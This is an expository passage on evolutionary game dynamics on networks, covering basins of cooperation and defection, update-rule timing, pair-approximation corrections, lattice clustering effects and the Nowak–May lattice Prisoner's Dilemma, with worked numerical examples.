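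The conditions are not necessary. In the 24-player network described earlier, a lone cooperator at first earns more than its neighbours, but everyone ends up defecting. When a condition fails, the effect may still be small. On a ring with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, a lone defector earns 1 and its neighbours earn 0.5, so the defector never switches. Its neighbours never switch either, because each is also next to a cooperator earning 2. The condition for full cooperation fails, but only one player defects forever.

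The same mismatch between recovery and basin size is more serious on the star. If a leaf in a fully cooperating star switches to defection, it earns b while the hub earns 8, so the leaf returns to cooperation. If the hub switches, it earns 9b, the leaves earn nothing, and everyone defects in the next step. Full cooperation recovers from nine of the ten possible single changes and fails the test because of the tenth. Its basin still contains 49 percent of all states, whereas on the complete graph, where full cooperation also fails the test, the basin is a single state.

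### Summed and averaged payoffs

When every player has the same degree, imitate-the-best gives the same outcome whether players add up their payoffs or average them. On a star, averaging instead of adding shrinks the basin of full cooperation from 502 states to one. With averaged payoffs, a cooperating hub earns at most 1 and any defecting leaf earns b, so the hub switches to defection as soon as one leaf defects, and the leaves follow.

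Epperlein and colleagues work out the conditions for a wheel, which is a ring of players who are all also linked to one central player. If the ring has n players, full cooperation recovers from one deviator if and only if

- T < (2 + S)/n with summed payoffs,
- T < (2 + S)/3 with averaged payoffs.

When the centre of a wheel defects and all n players around the ring cooperate, each ring player earns 1 from each of its two ring neighbours and S from the centre. The centre earns nT in total and T on average, so the size of the wheel matters only when payoffs are summed. In a Stag Hunt with T = 0.25 and S = −0.4 on a wheel with nine ring players, averaged payoffs give the centre 0.25 and its neighbours 0.53, so the centre returns to cooperation. Summed payoffs give the centre 2.25 and its neighbours 1.6, so all of them copy it and defect.

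Full defection likewise recovers from a lone cooperator if S < T/n with summed payoffs and if S < T/3 with averaged ones. The published theorem has R where S belongs, evidently by mistake, since a lone cooperator meets only defectors and earns S from each. Summing payoffs makes both full cooperation and full defection easier to upset from the centre, because it magnifies what the central player earns. In large networks with many hubs of different sizes, the hubs also influence one another, which neither the star nor the wheel can represent.

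### All at once or one at a time

The Snowdrift example given earlier, with ten players on a complete graph, T = 1.4 and S = 0.5, is a case of a general theorem. The theorem uses the formula given earlier for finite populations, which yields the number of cooperators at which both strategies earn the same:

m* = (NS − 1) / (T + S − 1).

In a Snowdrift game with enough players for a lone cooperator to do well, cooperators earn more than defectors when fewer than m* players cooperate, and less when more than m* do. Epperlein and colleagues prove that under synchronous updating, every start with fewer than m* cooperators leads to full cooperation in one step, except full defection. Every start with more than m* cooperators leads to full defection, except full cooperation. If m* is a whole number, a population with exactly m* cooperators doesn't change, because all payoffs are equal, but if one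 player switches strategy, the population moves to full cooperation or full defection.

This is the reverse of the Stag Hunt, where many cooperators lead to full cooperation. It happens because everyone reacts to the same information at the same time. When cooperators are rare, they earn more than defectors, so all the defectors switch together and push cooperation past its equilibrium level.

If the players revise one at a time in a fixed order, the overshoot disappears. When there are fewer than m* cooperators, each defector who gets a turn switches to cooperation. When there are more than m*, the next cooperator to get a turn defects. The number of cooperators therefore stays at m* if m* is a whole number and otherwise keeps crossing it. According to Epperlein and colleagues, this set of mixed states recovers from any single change if and only if m* lies between 2 and N − 2 and T + S >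 1. They also construct a cycle of N(N + 1) steps, or 110 for ten players, in which a group of cooperators slowly moves through the order of revision.

In the ten-player example, m* is 4.4. The cooperation level is 0.38 with synchronous updating and between 0.4 and 0.5 when one player revises at a time. These averages are fairly close, but the basins of full cooperation and full defection together contain every state under synchronous updating and only those two states when one player revises at a time.

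The order of revision can matter even more for a single deviator. Consider Snowdrift with T = 1.5 and S = 0.2, again with ten players on a complete graph. A lone cooperator earns 1.8 and each defector earns 1.5. With two cooperators, each earns 2.6 and each defector earns 3. What happens to a lone cooperator depends on the timing:

- If everyone revises together, all nine defectors copy the cooperator, and the result is full cooperation.
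- If players revise one at a time, the population alternates between one and two cooperators.
- If players 1 and 2 revise on even steps and the other eight on odd steps, and player 1 is the cooperator, player 2 joins it first. The eight others then see defectors earning more and stay put. Next, players 1 and 2 both switch, and the result is full defection.

Epperlein and colleagues use the third schedule to show that their conditions for recovery are not necessary for every order of revision, although the conditions are exact for synchronous and one-at-a-time updating.

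In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, the timing of updates matters much less on the three networks. On the complete graph, defectors earn more in every mixed state, so any order of revision leads to full defection. On the star, a cooperating hub with at least two cooperating leaves earns more than the defecting leaves whoever moves first, so the basins are still 502 and 522. On the ring, defection spreads from a lone defector to one neighbour instead of both. Once one neighbour has switched, each of the two defectors earns only b, and the cooperator on the other side has no reason to switch. Blocks of cooperators therefore shrink less, and some survive that would vanish under synchronous updating.

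### Mixed states and cycles on other networks

Two of the three networks above have no mixed states in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, but this depends on the payoffs as well as on the network. In *Coexistence equilibria of evolutionary games on graphs under deterministic imitation dynamics*, Epperlein, Siegmund and colleagues prove that every network has a resting state with both strategies for some payoffs. They also prove that for every relevant choice of payoffs, some network has such a state. For example, Snowdrift with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5 on a complete graph of ten players has a resting state with four cooperators, in which all ten players earn 6.

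Some populations repeat a cycle forever instead of settling. In well-mixed populations whose members have different payoffs, *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) finds that groups of only Prisoner's Dilemma players, or only Stag Hunt players, always settle, and that cycles come from players with Snowdrift payoffs.

Under synchronous updating, cycles on networks can have any length. Epperlein and Švígler (2018), in *On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs*, prove by explicit construction that for averaged payoffs, any of the four games (with T > S in Harmony) and any whole number p, there is a network and a starting state that repeats after exactly p steps. One of their examples has 36 players in a Snowdrift game with T = 1.24 and S = 0.45. Twenty of them form a ladder of five groups of four, and cooperation spreads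 from the first group to one more group at each step. A single defector is linked to every player in the other four groups, so its average payoff rises as cooperation spreads, from 0 to 0.26, 0.52, 0.78 and then 1.04. No cooperator can earn more than 1, so all the cooperators linked to the defector then copy it, which leaves only the first group cooperating on the ladder. The number of cooperators in the whole network goes through 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27, then returns to 11.

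Averaging over many steps from this start would give a steady cooperation level of 19/36, or about 0.53, and would hide the fivefold cycle. The networks are carefully designed, however, and the theorem does not give the share of starts that lead to cycles or how often cycles occur on networks not built for the purpose. Epperlein and Švígler also show that cycles of any length are possible on trees, which are networks without closed loops.

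Ties can also cause irregular behaviour. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) proves that, under deterministic copying in which players also play against themselves, every run ends in a fixed state or a cycle for almost all payoffs. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with one parameter between 0 and 1 on a network where everyone has k neighbours, the only possible exceptions are the parameter values 1/(1 + k), 2/(1 + k), and so on up to k/(1 + k). In practice, ties matter mostly when payoffs are round numbers.

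### Computing basins exactly

For a small network without helpful symmetry, a computer can find the basins, which can be worked out by hand for the star and the ring. In 2015, Daizhan Cheng and three co-authors put games on networks into matrix form using the semi-tensor product, which extends matrix multiplication to matrices whose sizes do not match. They number all the states and combine the players' individual update rules into one large matrix with a column for each state. Each column gives the next state if the rule is deterministic, or the probabilities of the possible next states if it is random.

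The survey *Matrix-Based Method for the Analysis and Control of Networked Evolutionary Games* (2023) works through an example with four players and 16 states under imitate-the-best, with ties settled by a fixed order of priority. The basins can be read directly from the transition matrix. States 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 10 and 11 lead to state 1, in which everyone plays the first strategy. States 6, 7, 8, 12, 14, 15 and 16 lead to state 16, in which everyone plays the second. States 4 and 13 have two players on each strategy. Each leads only to itself, and no other state leads to it. The four basins therefore contain 7/16, 7/16, 1/16 and 1/16 of the states. On larger networks, a state may take several steps to reach its final state, and each basin is found by tracing those steps backwards.

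Each additional player doubles the number of columns, so twenty players need about a million and thirty need about a billion. According to the survey, this growth is the main obstacle to using the method on large networks. Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of cases. On a star, only the hub's strategy and the number of cooperating leaves matter, so a ten-player star has 20 distinct cases instead of 1,024, and a star with 1,000 players has 2,000. Most networks can't be simplified this way. *Aggregation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics on Large-Scale Weighted Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2026) applies the semi-tensor product to large networks whose links differ in strength.

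Another method is to sample starting states and follow the shapes that cooperators form, which can explain the outcome as the blocks of three do on the ring. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) does this for imitate-the-best with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1 and 2, setting each player's starting strategy by a coin toss. It compares the clusters of cooperators on lattices with those on random regular networks to find which network features allow a cluster to form, grow and last.

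## Why does having few neighbours move the line between the basins?

Basins can be counted exactly only on networks of up to a few dozen players, and sampling larger ones can measure a basin but doesn't explain its size. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) explains it with a short formula for very large networks on which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. Under weak selection, the fraction of cooperators changes as it would in a well-mixed population playing a game with different payoffs. The network adds a correction to S and subtracts the same amount from T, which moves the threshold fraction in a Stag Hunt. With S = −0.5, T = 0.5 and four neighbours, death-birth updating lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10.

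### Clusters form quickly, and cooperation changes slowly

Copying produces clusters even when payoffs have no effect. A player who has just copied a neighbour has at least one neighbour with the same strategy, so cooperators soon have more cooperating neighbours than chance alone would give them. Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate how many more by pair approximation, a method from population biology that follows linked pairs of players instead of whole networks:

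1. Describe the population by two numbers: x, the fraction of cooperators, and q, the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. Together they determine how common each kind of linked pair is.
2. Assume that a player's neighbours influence one another only through that player. The frequency of any larger group then follows from the frequencies of pairs.
3. Work out how fast each number changes. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to zero. Only payoffs favour one strategy over the other, so x changes at a rate proportional to w. Copying changes q whatever the payoffs are, so q settles long before x has moved noticeably.
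4. Hold x fixed and find where q settles, which is q = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1).
5. Put this value into the equation for x and keep only the terms proportional to w.

When each player has k = 4 neighbours and a fraction x = 0.10 of players cooperate, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.40 and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.07. Among any k − 1 of its neighbours, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector does. This difference is the same for every x and every k, and Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) base their explanation of cooperation on it in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. Having few neighbours moves the threshold because one extra cooperator matters a great deal among three neighbours and very little among fifty.

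The separation of speeds also makes the starting arrangement unimportant. If cooperators start in random positions, there are no clusters and q equals x, but under weak selection clusters form while x is still close to its starting value. Under strong selection, cooperators can lose much of their share before clusters form, and the calculation no longer applies.

### The correction for each update rule

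The fifth step gives an equation of the same form as the well-mixed one. Apart from a constant that sets the speed,

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [S + D + x(1 − S − T)],

where D is the correction. The threshold fraction is the value of x at which the bracket is zero:

x = (S + D) / (S + T − 1).

With D = 0 this is the well-mixed threshold. The size of D depends on k, on the payoffs and on the update rule. With R = 1 and P = 0, the corrections are:

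| Update rule | Correction D |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | (1 + S − T) / (k − 2) |
| Imitation | (k + 3 + 3S − 3T) / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |
| Death-birth | (k + 1 + S − T) / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |

Under imitation updating, a random player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, each with probability proportional to the fitness of the player who holds it. This rule differs from both imitate-the-best and proportional imitation. The Fermi rule leads to the same correction as birth-death updating when β is small.

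Each correction combines R − P and S − T. R − P, which is 1 here, is how much better cooperators do among themselves than defectors do among themselves. S − T is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's when the two meet. Birth-death updating weights the two terms equally. Death-birth updating weights R − P more heavily than S − T, by a factor of k + 1, and imitation updating falls in between, with a factor of (k + 3)/3. All three corrections shrink towards zero as k grows, so a network with very many links per player behaves like a well-mixed population.

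### How far the threshold moves

The table applies the formula to two Stag Hunts with S = −0.5. BD stands for birth-death, IM for imitation and DB for death-birth.

| Neighbours | BD, T = 0.5 | IM, T = 0.5 | DB, T = 0.5 | BD, T = 0.8 | IM, T = 0.8 | DB, T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
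| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.50 | full cooperation | full cooperation | full defection | 0.21 | full cooperation |

With three neighbours, one of the two basins sometimes disappears, and every mixed start leads to the outcome shown.

For T = 0.8, four neighbours and death-birth updating, the cooperation level is 0.81 when the starting fraction of cooperators is drawn uniformly at random, compared with 0.29 in a well-mixed population. When a coin toss sets the starting strategy of each of 1,000 players, the level is almost 1 with four neighbours and almost 0 in a well-mixed population.

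Under death-birth updating with four neighbours and T = 0.5, 10 percent cooperators are enough for a cooperator to earn as much as a defector when the two compete for an empty place. Suppose a player dies and two of its neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, compete to replace it. The cooperator's other three neighbours include 1.2 cooperators on average, and it earns 0.3 from its games with them. The defector's other three include 0.2 cooperators, and it earns 0.1. The player who died was a cooperator with probability 0.3, so its game with each competitor adds −0.05 to the cooperator's average payoff and 0.15 to the defector's. Both competitors therefore average 0.25 in total. In a well-mixed population with 10 percent cooperators, a cooperator would average −0.35 per game and a defector 0.05.

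Under birth-death updating, the number of cooperators changes only when a cooperator or a defector reproduces into the place of a neighbour of the other type. In such a pair, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore have (k − 2)x + 1 cooperating neighbours on average. As a share of k, this is always closer to one half than x, the share of cooperators in the population. With T = 0.8, cooperators do as well as defectors when 71 percent of the neighbours of each cooperate. If players have four neighbours and 71 percent of the population cooperates, only 61 percent of the pair's neighbours cooperate on average. That local share reaches 71 percent only when 93 percent of the population cooperates.

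Birth-death updating therefore moves the threshold away from one half, which makes the larger basin larger still. For S = −0.2 and T = 0.5, the threshold is 0.29 in a well-mixed population and 0.07 when each player has four neighbours. Under this rule, having few neighbours can help cooperators in a Stag Hunt, though it never does in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma that most theoretical work uses.

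If all starting fractions are equally likely, the formula gives full cooperation the larger basin when T − S is less than 1 under birth-death updating, less than (k + 3)/(k + 1) under imitation updating and less than (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death-birth updating. The last two numbers are examples of what *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* calls the structure coefficient, σ, which summarises the effect of a population's structure under weak selection. According to that review, the critical ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost is (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), which equals k under death-birth updating.

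Basins also affect the chance that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors. If payoffs had no effect, this would happen by luck with probability 1/N in a population of N players. Under death-birth updating, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the chance exceeds 1/N when the threshold on the network is below one third. In the game with T = 0.5, the threshold is 0.10 when everyone has four neighbours, so selection helps a lone cooperator. When everyone has eight, the threshold is 0.35, which is slightly too high.

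### A Prisoner's Dilemma with two basins

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from defecting against a cooperator is T − 1, and the loss avoided by defecting against a defector is −S. The correction D reduces both by the same amount, so the game on the network depends on which of them it cancels:

- If D is smaller than both, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and everyone ends up defecting.
- If D exceeds the gain but not the loss, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, with one basin for full cooperation and one for full defection.
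- If D exceeds the loss but not the gain, the game becomes Snowdrift, and cooperators and defectors coexist.
- If D exceeds both, everyone ends up cooperating.

Ohtsuki and Nowak give examples of the two middle cases for death-birth updating with three neighbours. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and avoids a loss of 8 by defecting against a defector. The network correction subtracts 3 from both, which removes the gain but leaves a loss of 5. Cooperation takes over from any start with more than 5/7 cooperators and dies out below that. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, the gain is 3 and the loss is 1. The correction is 2, which removes the loss but leaves a gain of 1, and the population settles at half cooperators from any mixed start.

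The weak Prisoner's Dilemma can't become a Stag Hunt in this way, because S = 0 and there is no loss to avoid. For b between 1 and 2, none of the three update rules produces two basins. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, everyone ends up cooperating if b is below about 1.36. Above that, the population settles at a mixture, with 70 percent cooperators at b = 1.5 and 34 percent at b = 1.9. Under birth-death updating, everyone defects. Zhang and colleagues found a split between full cooperation and full defection in the same game on scale-free networks, so that split must come from something the equation leaves out, such as unequal numbers of links or stronger selection.

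Having few neighbours can also remove a mixed state. In Snowdrift with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, a well-mixed population settles at 50 percent cooperators. Under death-birth updating, the share rises to 90 percent with four neighbours and 100 percent with three. Ohtsuki and Nowak find that death-birth and imitation updating always raise cooperation in Snowdrift. Birth-death updating raises it only if cooperators are the majority at the well-mixed equilibrium, and lowers it if they are the minority.

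### The donation game flips all at once

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, and a defector does neither. Here b is a benefit, not the temptation of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, so the gain from defecting against a cooperator equals the loss avoided by defecting against a defector. The correction therefore cancels both at the same point, and the game turns from a Prisoner's Dilemma into Harmony without passing through a Stag Hunt or Snowdrift, so there is never a threshold fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

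For death-birth updating, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (b − kc) × k / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

From every mixed start, cooperation spreads if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is greater than the number of neighbours k, and dies out if it is less. With four neighbours, raising b/c from 3.9 to 4.1 therefore changes the basin size of full cooperation from 0 to 1, whatever distribution the starts are drawn from. The basin size doesn't jump like this in a Stag Hunt, because the threshold there moves smoothly with the payoffs.

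Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the rule with the same competition for an empty place. The cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours. Its other neighbours include one more cooperator than the defector's do, so it receives one more benefit b, and the difference between their payoffs is b − kc. Under imitation updating the condition is b/c > k + 2, because the revising player's own payoff also counts, and defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators next to them. Under birth-death updating, the neighbouring cooperator and defector receive the same benefits and only the cooperator pays, so defectors always win.

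To test the rule, Ohtsuki and colleagues placed one cooperator at random among 99 or 499 defectors and ran the game a million times for each setting, with w = 0.01. They used rings, lattices, random regular networks, random networks and scale-free networks with between two and ten neighbours on average. Lone cooperators did better than chance only where b/c exceeded k, but b/c sometimes had to be noticeably larger than k, especially on networks where the number of neighbours varied and averaged ten. The rule fitted the larger populations better.

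These simulations measure small departures from luck, which are very different from a jump in basin size from 0 to 1. The diffusion equation in their supplement connects the two. For the donation game, its solution gives the probability of full cooperation from a starting fraction y as

(1 − exp(−Ay)) / (1 − exp(−A)), with A = wN(b − kc).

When w = 0.01, c = 1, each player has four neighbours and half the players cooperate at the start, the probability of full cooperation with N = 100 players is 0.38 at b = 3, 0.50 at b = 4 and 0.62 at b = 5. With N = 1,000, the probabilities are 0.007, 0.50 and 0.993. The sharp basins of the replicator equation appear only when wN is large, even though w itself has to be small.

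### When the equation holds

*The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* (Chen, 2020) proves that under death-birth updating, the fraction of players using each strategy follows a replicator equation as the population grows, typically under the same two requirements, that w is much larger than 1/N and much smaller than 1. The proof covers many networks with unequal degrees, including networks with short loops, as long as no player has a disproportionate share of the links. The constants in the equation depend on the probability that players a few links apart inherited their strategies from separate ancestors, and in general they have no simple formula.

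Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured that their equation would also hold on many networks with unequal degrees, with the average degree in place of k. Chen proves that a replicator equation holds on many such networks, but doesn't prove that the average degree determines its constants.

*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) studies networks made of large communities with few links between them. Players in the same community have the same number of neighbours, but this number can differ between communities. The equation uses the average of the communities' corrections, weighted by their size, which can differ substantially from the correction at the average number of neighbours. Suppose half the players have three neighbours and half have five, in the Stag Hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.5 under death-birth updating. The average correction is 0.51, which is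 enough to remove the basin of full defection. If everyone has four neighbours, the correction is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10. But the equation applies one overall fraction of cooperators to all communities, so it can't describe a network on which one community cooperates while another defects, a likely outcome in a Stag Hunt when communities have few links between them.

Short loops cause errors in the second step of the pair approximation, because two of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other influence each other directly. The method is exact on an infinite tree, which has no loops, and works well on large random regular networks, where short loops are rare. It is only a rough guide on a lattice. Roca and colleagues, whose simulations use much stronger selection, find that clustering and the update rule both change the outcome.

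The formulas also apply only with at least three neighbours, because k − 2 appears in the denominators. On a ring, the descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken block, so Ohtsuki and colleagues could calculate the result directly. Under weak selection in large populations, cooperation in the donation game requires b/c > 2 with death-birth updating and b/c > 4 with imitation updating, the same thresholds the general rules give for k = 2.

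The starting arrangement matters again in small populations. If payoffs have no effect, n cooperators in a population of N have an n/N chance of taking over. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* compares their actual chance on regular networks with this baseline. Whether weak selection raises their chance above n/N depends on the starting mix of cooperators and defectors within two links of each player. Two arrangements with the same number of cooperators can therefore need different benefits from cooperation before selection favours the cooperators.

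### Payoffs that respond to behaviour

In some models the players' behaviour changes the game itself. *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) adds a shared environment to Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for birth-death updating. The state of the environment ranges from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). Cooperators improve it and defectors degrade it, and θ is the rate of improvement divided by the rate of degradation. As the environment goes from replete to depleted, the payoffs of cooperating and defecting gradually swap.

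With R = 5, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0 in the replete environment, cooperating gives the higher payoff when the environment is good, and defecting does when it is bad. The two stable end states are full cooperation in a replete environment and full defection in a depleted one. Wang and colleagues measured the basin of the cooperative state from a million random combinations of cooperator fraction and environmental state. More neighbours enlarged the basin when θ was high and shrank it when θ was low.

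The line between the basins depends on how fast strategies change relative to the environment. If strategies changed much faster than the environment, the starting environment alone would determine the outcome, and half of the starting points would lie in the favourable basin. If strategies changed much more slowly, the starting fraction of cooperators would determine the outcome, and the favourable basin would contain a share θ/(1 + θ) of the starting points, or 64 percent for θ = 1.8 and 41 percent for θ = 0.7. In the equations of Wang and colleagues, more neighbours slow the change in strategies, which moves the basin size away from one half.

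This result depends on how time is scaled. Ohtsuki and Nowak's full equation for birth-death updating includes a factor of w(k − 2)²/(k − 1), which they drop because it affects only the speed. Dropping it is harmless when only strategies change. Here the environment also changes, at its own speed, and Wang and colleagues leave the factor out while varying k. Restoring it would make strategies change faster with more neighbours, which would reverse the effect on the basin.

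For other payoffs, the same model can settle at partial cooperation or never settle. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 3.6 and P = 0, three neighbours and θ = 1.8, one basin leads to full defection and the other to a replete environment with 7/8 cooperators. If the game in the replete environment is a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation and the environment rise and fall forever, whatever the number of neighbours.

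Feedback can also work against the players' current behaviour. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026), each link has its own environment. Cooperation tends to make it rich, which favours defection, and defection tends to deplete it, which favours cooperation. Players revise their strategies by the Fermi rule with β = 5, so selection is not weak. In the paper's analysis of a well-mixed population, full cooperation and full defection are often both stable. In simulations of a complete graph with 1,000 players, populations that started with 20 percent cooperators or fewer approached full defection, those that started with 40 percent or more approached full cooperation, and those that started with 30 percent could go either way.

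This split disappeared when players had few neighbours. With the same payoffs and 10,000 players who each had ten random neighbours, cooperation grew from every starting share of cooperators tested, including 1 percent. With four random neighbours each, the population moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation from every start. Pair approximation, used here without the weak-selection simplification, predicted both changes. It was less accurate on a square lattice, where each player also has four neighbours but short loops are common.

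## What do clustering and the update rule change?

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation assumes that networks have no triangles and that payoffs barely affect who copies whom. Neither holds on lattices under the update rules that most simulations use, so Roca and colleagues simulated the games directly. They combined 41 values of S between −1 and 1 with 41 values of T between 0 and 2, which gives 1,681 games covering all four types. For each game they ran 100 simulations of 10,000 players on lattices with four, six or eight neighbours, normally starting with a random half of the players cooperating. They then repeated everything on random regular networks with the same number of neighbours. A lattice may differ from a well-mixed population simply because its players have few neighbours, so the comparison with random regular networks isolates the effect of how the links are arranged.

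### How triangles help cooperation spread

Under proportional imitation, the networks made almost no difference in Harmony and in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt and lowered it, by less, in Snowdrift. As players had more neighbours, these effects grew stronger on lattices but faded on random regular networks, where they were already weak. With four neighbours, the lattice and the random network gave similar results, but with six or eight the lattice produced far more cooperation in the Stag Hunt. The four-neighbour lattice has no triangles, while the six- and eight-neighbour lattices have a clustering of about 0.4.

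Roca and colleagues explain this through the fraction of cooperators among each player's neighbours. If a player has k neighbours and a fraction y of them cooperate, it earns k[y + (1 − y)S] by cooperating and kyT by defecting. These are the well-mixed payoffs with the local fraction in place of the overall one, so the threshold S/(S + T − 1) applies to the local fraction. In a Stag Hunt, the fraction of cooperators can therefore be below the threshold in the population as a whole but above it in some neighbourhoods.

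When S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the threshold is 0.65, so a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperators ends in full defection. Roca and colleagues found that the same start leads to full cooperation on the eight-neighbour lattice. About 14 percent of players at this start have at least six cooperators among their eight neighbours, which puts them above the threshold. That share is the same on a random regular network, so the difference between the two networks must arise after the start.

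Suppose a defector copies a cooperator that has six cooperating neighbours. On the eight-neighbour lattice, two neighbours share three other neighbours on average, and most of these shared neighbours will be cooperators. If half of its other neighbours cooperate, the new cooperator has about 5.6 cooperators among its eight neighbours, or 70 percent, which is above the threshold. On a network without triangles it would have 4.5, or 56 percent, which is below the threshold. With triangles, the new cooperator is therefore likely to do well and be copied in turn. Snapshots of the simulation fit this account. Isolated cooperators disappear in the first few steps, while those with many cooperating neighbours grow into clusters that fill the lattice.

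The same clustering lowers cooperation in Snowdrift, where cooperators do best when they are rare. The population stops changing when the local fraction of cooperators reaches the equilibrium mixture, and because cooperators are bunched together, the overall fraction is still below that mixture. A cluster of cooperators raises the payoff of the defectors around it more than that of its own members, so it soon breaks up. Clustering therefore lowers cooperation less in Snowdrift than it raises it in the Stag Hunt.

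When Roca and colleagues randomly rewired 1 percent of the lattice's links without changing any player's degree, the final states hardly changed under any of the four update rules they tried. The shortcuts only helped clusters spread faster. Clustering alone is not enough, because the triangles must also overlap across the whole network for cooperation to pass from one to the next. According to *Evolutionary game theory*, networks made of fully connected groups with a few links between them are highly clustered but behave like the four-neighbour lattice.

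### Why the starting fraction matters under one rule and not the other

On the eight-neighbour lattice, the starting fraction of cooperators affects which Stag Hunts end in full cooperation under proportional imitation, but not under imitate-the-best. This is because the outcome under imitate-the-best depends on whether a straight border between cooperators and defectors advances, which two payoffs determine.

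Imagine a long straight front with cooperators on one side and defectors on the other. A cooperator in the front row has two cooperating neighbours beside it, three behind it and three defectors ahead, so it earns 5 + 3S. A defector in the front row has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. The only cooperators it can see are in the opposite front row, so it switches if

5 + 3S > 3T, or T − S < 5/3.

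Every defector in the row makes the same comparison at the same time, so the whole row switches to cooperation and the new front is straight again. On the six-neighbour lattice, a cooperator at the front earns 4 + 2S and a defector there earns 2T, so the front advances if T − S < 2. On the eight-neighbour lattice, the front stands still if T − S is greater than 5/3. The cooperators in the front row don't switch, because the players behind them earn 8, which is more than the 3T a defector at the front earns for any T in the range.

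The condition T − S < 5/3 holds in 17 out of 18 Stag Hunts. A well-mixed population starting with half cooperators reaches full cooperation only if T − S < 1, which holds in half of Stag Hunts. The condition T − S < 5/3 also holds in two ninths of Prisoner's Dilemmas, all with S close to 0 and T close to 1.

Even a small cluster can have a straight front. In a two-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each of the two middle players has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5 + 3S, and the defector facing it earns 3T, the same payoffs as along an infinite front. The block therefore grows under the same condition as an infinite front advances, and once it has grown it has straight fronts on all four sides.

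This also means that the outcome must depend on the starting fraction once cooperators are too rare to form a cluster that can grow. With 10,000 players in random positions, the expected number of two-by-three blocks of cooperators, counting both orientations, drops to one when about 19 percent of the players start as cooperators. With a million players, it drops to one at about 9 percent. Other shapes can grow too, so the fraction needed is probably lower. Cooperation under imitate-the-best still has a threshold, but it depends on population size and can be far below the starting fractions that researchers normally use.

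Under proportional imitation, the front doesn't stay straight, because the rule is random and only some defectors in the front row switch. In the game with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a cooperator on a straight front earns 3.05 and a defector earns 1.95, so cooperators have the advantage. But a defector who switches alone then has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones and earns −0.25, while the defectors beside it now earn 2.6. It is likely to switch back. In *Spatial Games*, a chapter of *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Nowak (2006) writes that "irregular boundaries favor defectors". No small cluster is certain to grow, and the outcome depends on the overall number of cooperators, as in a well-mixed population, although the threshold is lower. Roca and colleagues found more cooperation on the lattice than in a well-mixed population at every starting fraction they tried.

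An earlier survey, Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), reported instead that space tends to even out the effect of the starting fraction of cooperators in the Stag Hunt. Hauert simulated 51-by-51 lattices that started with 20 or 80 percent cooperators. Roca and colleagues reject these runs as too short. They lasted only 48 generations, so near the border between the two outcomes, clusters that were still growing counted as mixtures. Hauert kept the runs short so that clusters would not reach around the lattice and meet themselves, and acknowledged that this overestimates the share of the rarer strategy.

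### The lattice Prisoner's Dilemma of 1992

Interest in games on networks began largely with a 1992 result by Martin Nowak and Robert May on the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. They placed players on a square lattice, where each played its eight neighbours and itself, and all players updated at the same time by imitate-the-best. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely on the lattice, whereas a well-mixed population would have ended in full defection. For some values of b, the patterns they formed never stopped changing.

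Nowak's chapter works through the version without self-play. Since S = 0, the condition for a straight front to advance becomes b < 5/3. Defectors have their own way of spreading, at corners. A defector at the corner of a large square of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b, and the best-paid cooperators nearby earn 8, so defection spreads from the corner if b > 8/5. This gives three regimes:

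| Temptation | What can grow | Typical long-run state on a 100-by-100 lattice |
|---|---|---|
| b < 8/5 | only clusters of cooperators | mostly cooperators, with lines or isolated spots of defectors |
| 8/5 < b < 5/3 | clusters of both | constantly changing clusters, about 30 percent cooperators |
| b > 5/3 | only clusters of defectors | mostly defectors, with a few static clusters of cooperators |

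With self-play, as in the original model, the corner defector's payoff of 5b must exceed 9, and the straight front moves if 3b < 6. The middle regime therefore runs from b = 1.8 to b = 2, where cooperators make up about 32 percent of the population.

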